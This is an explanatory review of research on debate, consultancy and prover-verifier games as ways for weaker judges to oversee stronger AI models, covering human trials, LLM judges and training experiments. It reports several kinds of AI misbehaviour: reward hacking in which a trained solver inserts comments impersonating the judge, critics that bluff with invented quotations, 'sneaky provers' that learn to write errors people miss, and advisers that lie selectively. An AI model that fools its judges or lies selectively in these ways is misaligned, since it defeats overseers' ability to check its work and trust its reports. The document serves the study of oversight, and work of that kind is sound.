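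In the eight-module program, a coin flip would decide whether the consultant argues "safe" or "flawed". A consultant arguing "flawed" has to name a module, so the judge finds the flaw if there is one and otherwise approves. A consultant arguing "safe" leaves the rate of wrong approvals at 7/16. The average rate across the two cases is 7/32, or about 22%, compared with zero in debate. A model that always wants approval would cause twice as many wrong approvals as this consultant, because when the program is flawed, the coin makes the consultant argue for the truth half the time.

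### Trials with people

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI advisers. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Consultants who agreed with a person's existing view tended to reinforce it whether or not it was right, and people often resisted consultants who disagreed with them.

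In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge statements on ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of biological molecules). About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. The advisers were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

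Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant gain. It went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. Each person judged only one case, so nobody could learn from earlier debates.

The 16-point gain is weaker evidence for debate than it seems. The debate group started well below 50%, and people who tossed a coin after reading would also have moved up to about 50%. The percentages imply roughly 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. At those sample sizes, the final 9-point gap between the groups has a margin of error of about 15 points.

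Carro and colleagues got a larger improvement by pooling people's votes and weighting them by confidence, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Confidence after a debate was also informative. Judgements made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements were that confident. An overseer could approve only the cases that judges feel sure about, but this would leave most cases undecided.

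### Language models as judges

The same debates helped language models less. Without advice, Claude Sonnet 4 was right about 85% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 79% after debate and 77% after consultancy, though only the fall after consultancy was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% with debate, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72% to 48%.

A judge that already gets 85% right has little to gain from advice, and in a debate half of that advice supports a false answer. The difference between people and models in this trial may therefore come partly from how much they knew beforehand.

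In Elasky and Nakasako's experiments, a proposer solved a coding or logic problem and defended its own solution rather than an assigned side, with or without a second model commenting on it. Debate did not meaningfully improve on consultancy when GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B were the debaters and smaller models from the same families were the judges.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, then found gains from debate with stronger models. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and the judge could see each problem and its proposed solution in full. The critic was free to agree with the proposer. On three of five pairings of debater and judge, debate raised the judge's macro-F1 score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right solutions and wrong ones. Most of the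 gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions. The share it accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, and it rejected hardly any more of the right ones.

On the other two pairings, debate made no difference. The critics in those pairings were no better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges tended to summarise the critic's claims instead of checking them. The eight-module program gives the same result when the opponent finds flaws no more often than a random inspection would. A later version, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, concludes that debate helps only when the judge has a minimum level of capability, although the May paper found that the judge's own success at solving the problems didn't predict where debate helped. Five pairings are too few to choose between these explanations.

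Opposition may also have contributed little to the gain. The critic could agree, and the experiment didn't reward it for disagreeing. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so most of the gain came from a single independent critique.

### Rewarding a model for winning

In all of these trials, the incentive is an instruction in a prompt. Debate was meant as a training method, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested it as one in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using competition mathematics. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class with a weaker, fixed judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In the baseline, the judge voted eight times on each solution, and the model received a reward of r, the fraction of votes that accepted the solution. In debate, the same network also played a critic, which received 1 − r. The researchers used the correct answers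 only to measure the results.

The baseline model learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell from a peak of 72.6%. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline's peak and that result.

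Two percentage points aren't much. It matters more that the debate-trained model didn't get worse, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked. This is the best evidence so far that an opponent limits what a model gains by misleading its judge.

The critic learned to mislead the judge too. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will produce this behavior by default unless developers restrict the players. They limited critiques to at most 150 words, which also makes it harder to explain a subtle error. They discuss a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate even as the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections.

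Some runs prompted the critic to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, and it picked at details just like a critic prompted to attack. The reward had overridden the instruction, which is a reason for caution about trials that set incentives only through prompts.

When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, the critic began to bluff. It made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Giving the solver a rebuttal brought accuracy nearly back to its level with the normal judge. So rebuttals may be more useful in training, where critics learn to bluff, than in one-off trials with critics that haven't learned to.

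In preliminary runs that allowed draws, debate did no better than the baseline. That fits the earlier argument that opponents need a reason to disagree, though a preliminary result is weak evidence about the cause. A fixed critic that didn't learn alongside the solver also did no better than the baseline.

*Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), by the research group Arcadia Alignment, reports a different result for fixed critics. The group simulated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then selecting the ones that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered their accuracy. Adding a critic corrected this, but selecting the most damaging critique from every ten made almost no further difference.

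These results may not conflict. Choosing the best of ten or twenty solutions puts far less pressure on a critic than a long training run, in which the solver can learn to get past any critic that doesn't change. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a stronger critic may matter only once the solver has started to exploit the weaker one. Its main experiment covered just 28 questions, so it could easily have missed a small benefit.

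### Advisers told to find the truth together

Few trials give both advisers the same aim. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It used 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In the debate condition, each model had to keep defending its first answer. In the other condition, both were told to find the truth, identify the main point of disagreement and change their answers if persuaded. Weaker models acted as judges.

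| How the judge decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Alone | 19.6% |
| After a debate | 49.2% |
| After independent arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| After the models collaborate | 62.1% |
| By always trusting the more accurate of the two models | 64.6% |

Debate was no better than tossing a coin between the two answers, which would have been right 50% of the time. Collaboration did better than debate but worse than trusting the stronger model. The judge decided little under collaboration, because the advisers agreed on about 98% of the questions and the judge accepted the agreed answer almost every time.

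On roughly a third of the questions, the advisers agreed on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. Collaboration did better than debate only when the judge was weak, and debate did about 3 points better with stronger judges.

The researchers assume that the advisers are generally honest, and say that both methods are similarly vulnerable if they aren't. That seems right if both advisers lie. If only one does, collaboration looks riskier, because the liar can talk the honest adviser out of the right answer, and the judge then hears no dissent. Even without a liar, 36% of GPT-4o's moves were switches from the right answer to the wrong one. In a debate, the honest adviser keeps its answer, so the judge at least learns that someone disagrees.

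Carro and colleagues saw a similar problem when several copies of Claude Sonnet 4 judged a debate together. Requiring them to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Counting their votes separately worked better.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Some training games combine shared and opposed incentives. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues train one model to play two roles on grade-school mathematics problems. The model earns reward as a "helpful prover" for correct solutions that convince a smaller model, the verifier, and as a "sneaky prover" for incorrect solutions that convince it. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, so its incentives align with the helpful prover's and conflict with the sneaky prover's.

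Kirchner and colleagues wanted solutions that are easy to check, because training a model only to get the right answer had made its solutions harder to follow. In the game, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. As training went on, people working under time pressure got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions but worse at checking the sneaky prover's.

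The same training that makes honest work easier to check also teaches a model to write errors that people miss. The developer can use the model only in its helpful role, but a deceptive model could still use what it learned in the sneaky role while the developer believes it is being helpful. The verifier offers some protection because it has trained on sneaky solutions, but that training needs problems with known answers.

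The helpful prover is also less accurate than a model trained only for correctness, a loss that researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to reduce it by letting one model solve the problem and training another to rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it. The rewriter has a faithful role and a sneaky one. In the sneaky role, it is given the correct answer so that it can avoid that answer without solving the problem. The paper proves that at equilibrium the faithful rewriter stays true to the original solution, and the verifier can tell whether the answer is correct.

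### Earlier trials with a hidden text

Much of debate's early experimental support came from reading tests in which the advisers could see a story and the judge couldn't. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues used human debaters and human judges. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Many of the errors in consultancies occurred because the consultant withheld the relevant evidence. The judges said consultancies were considerably harder, partly because they couldn't tell whether the consultant was lying. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer had a clear advantage.

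Khan and colleagues got clearer results with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They made GPT-4-Turbo more persuasive by generating 16 arguments at a time and choosing the best. After its debates, language-model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%. Without advice or the story, they were right 48% and 60% of the time.

More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. But in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that the AI judge accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. By the formula for consultancy, a judge that accepts 90% of answers can't be right more than 60% of the time, even if it accepts every correct one. The low score therefore reflected the judge's gullibility as well as the lack of an opposing adviser.

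Arnesen, Rein and Michael corrected for this in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They trained a judge to give well-calibrated verdicts, then trained a Llama model to win debates against copies of itself and compared it with models trained as consultants. The judge became more accurate as the debaters improved, but not significantly more accurate as the consultants improved, so the gullible judge wasn't the only cause of the earlier difference between the two methods.

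Debaters can easily help a judge who cannot see the story by quoting the passage that settles the question. Much of debate's advantage disappears when the judge can read the whole story. This weakens these trials as evidence about supervising more capable models, because an overseer may have all the relevant documents and still not understand them.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, tested both situations on reading, mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. When advisers were assigned their answers, debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped on the reading tests with a hidden text but gave mixed results elsewhere. When advisers could choose their own answers, judges accepted fewer wrong answers after debates than after consultancies.

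Most of these experiments also left out the tree of claims that the theory relies on. For example, in a design that Anthropic (2023) described, the judge reads the whole argument instead of following one dispute down to a claim it can check. Anthropic expected this to make debates less brittle, but also to require enormous resources to settle some questions.

### An assigned side and a hidden aim

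A consultant defends a wrong answer because a prompt tells it to, and it may do so badly. Developers train models to be truthful, and such models often refuse to argue for answers they think are wrong, according to research cited by Jiang and colleagues. Carro and colleagues worried that their debaters would drift towards the same position, so they required each one to keep to one line of argument. A deceptive model might lie much more skilfully than these advisers. But assigning sides can also make consultancy look worse than it is, because most advisers in use choose their own answers and are right more than half the time.

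A model with its own aim can also choose when to lie. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones. In a consultancy, where the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, this judge would be right only 55% of the time. If the adviser instead lied on 5% of questions and gave the right answer on the rest, the same judge would be right 91% of the time. That average would hide the failures that matter most, because the judge would still believe 85% of the lies.

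Kenton and colleagues came closer to testing a hidden aim in 2026, when they told the solver to give wrong answers. At first it did, though it sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then brought its peak accuracy back to roughly the normal level, with or without a critic, but the critic again kept the judge from getting worse.

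With the weakened judge, they also told the critic to defend wrong solutions and attack right ones, as a colluding opponent might. The solver's peak accuracy was still about the same as in ordinary debate, but the critic kept inventing errors and the judge often accepted them. The payoffs remained opposed, so both players could get higher payoffs by ignoring their instructions.

This shows that training can override an instruction to mislead, but not that it would change an aim the model had learned. The researchers call prompted misalignment a mild test. Exploration hacking could prevent training from changing a learned aim. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which studies how debate performs with more capable models, likewise assumes that both debaters really oppose each other.

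No published study appears to compare debate directly with amplification or an assistance game. The four oversight games in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* include debate but not amplification or an assistance game. The 2018 amplification experiments and the AssistanceZero study can't substitute for a direct comparison because they used different tasks and measures. A fair comparison would give all three methods the same tasks, the same overseer and the same starting model, into which the researchers had deliberately trained an aim.
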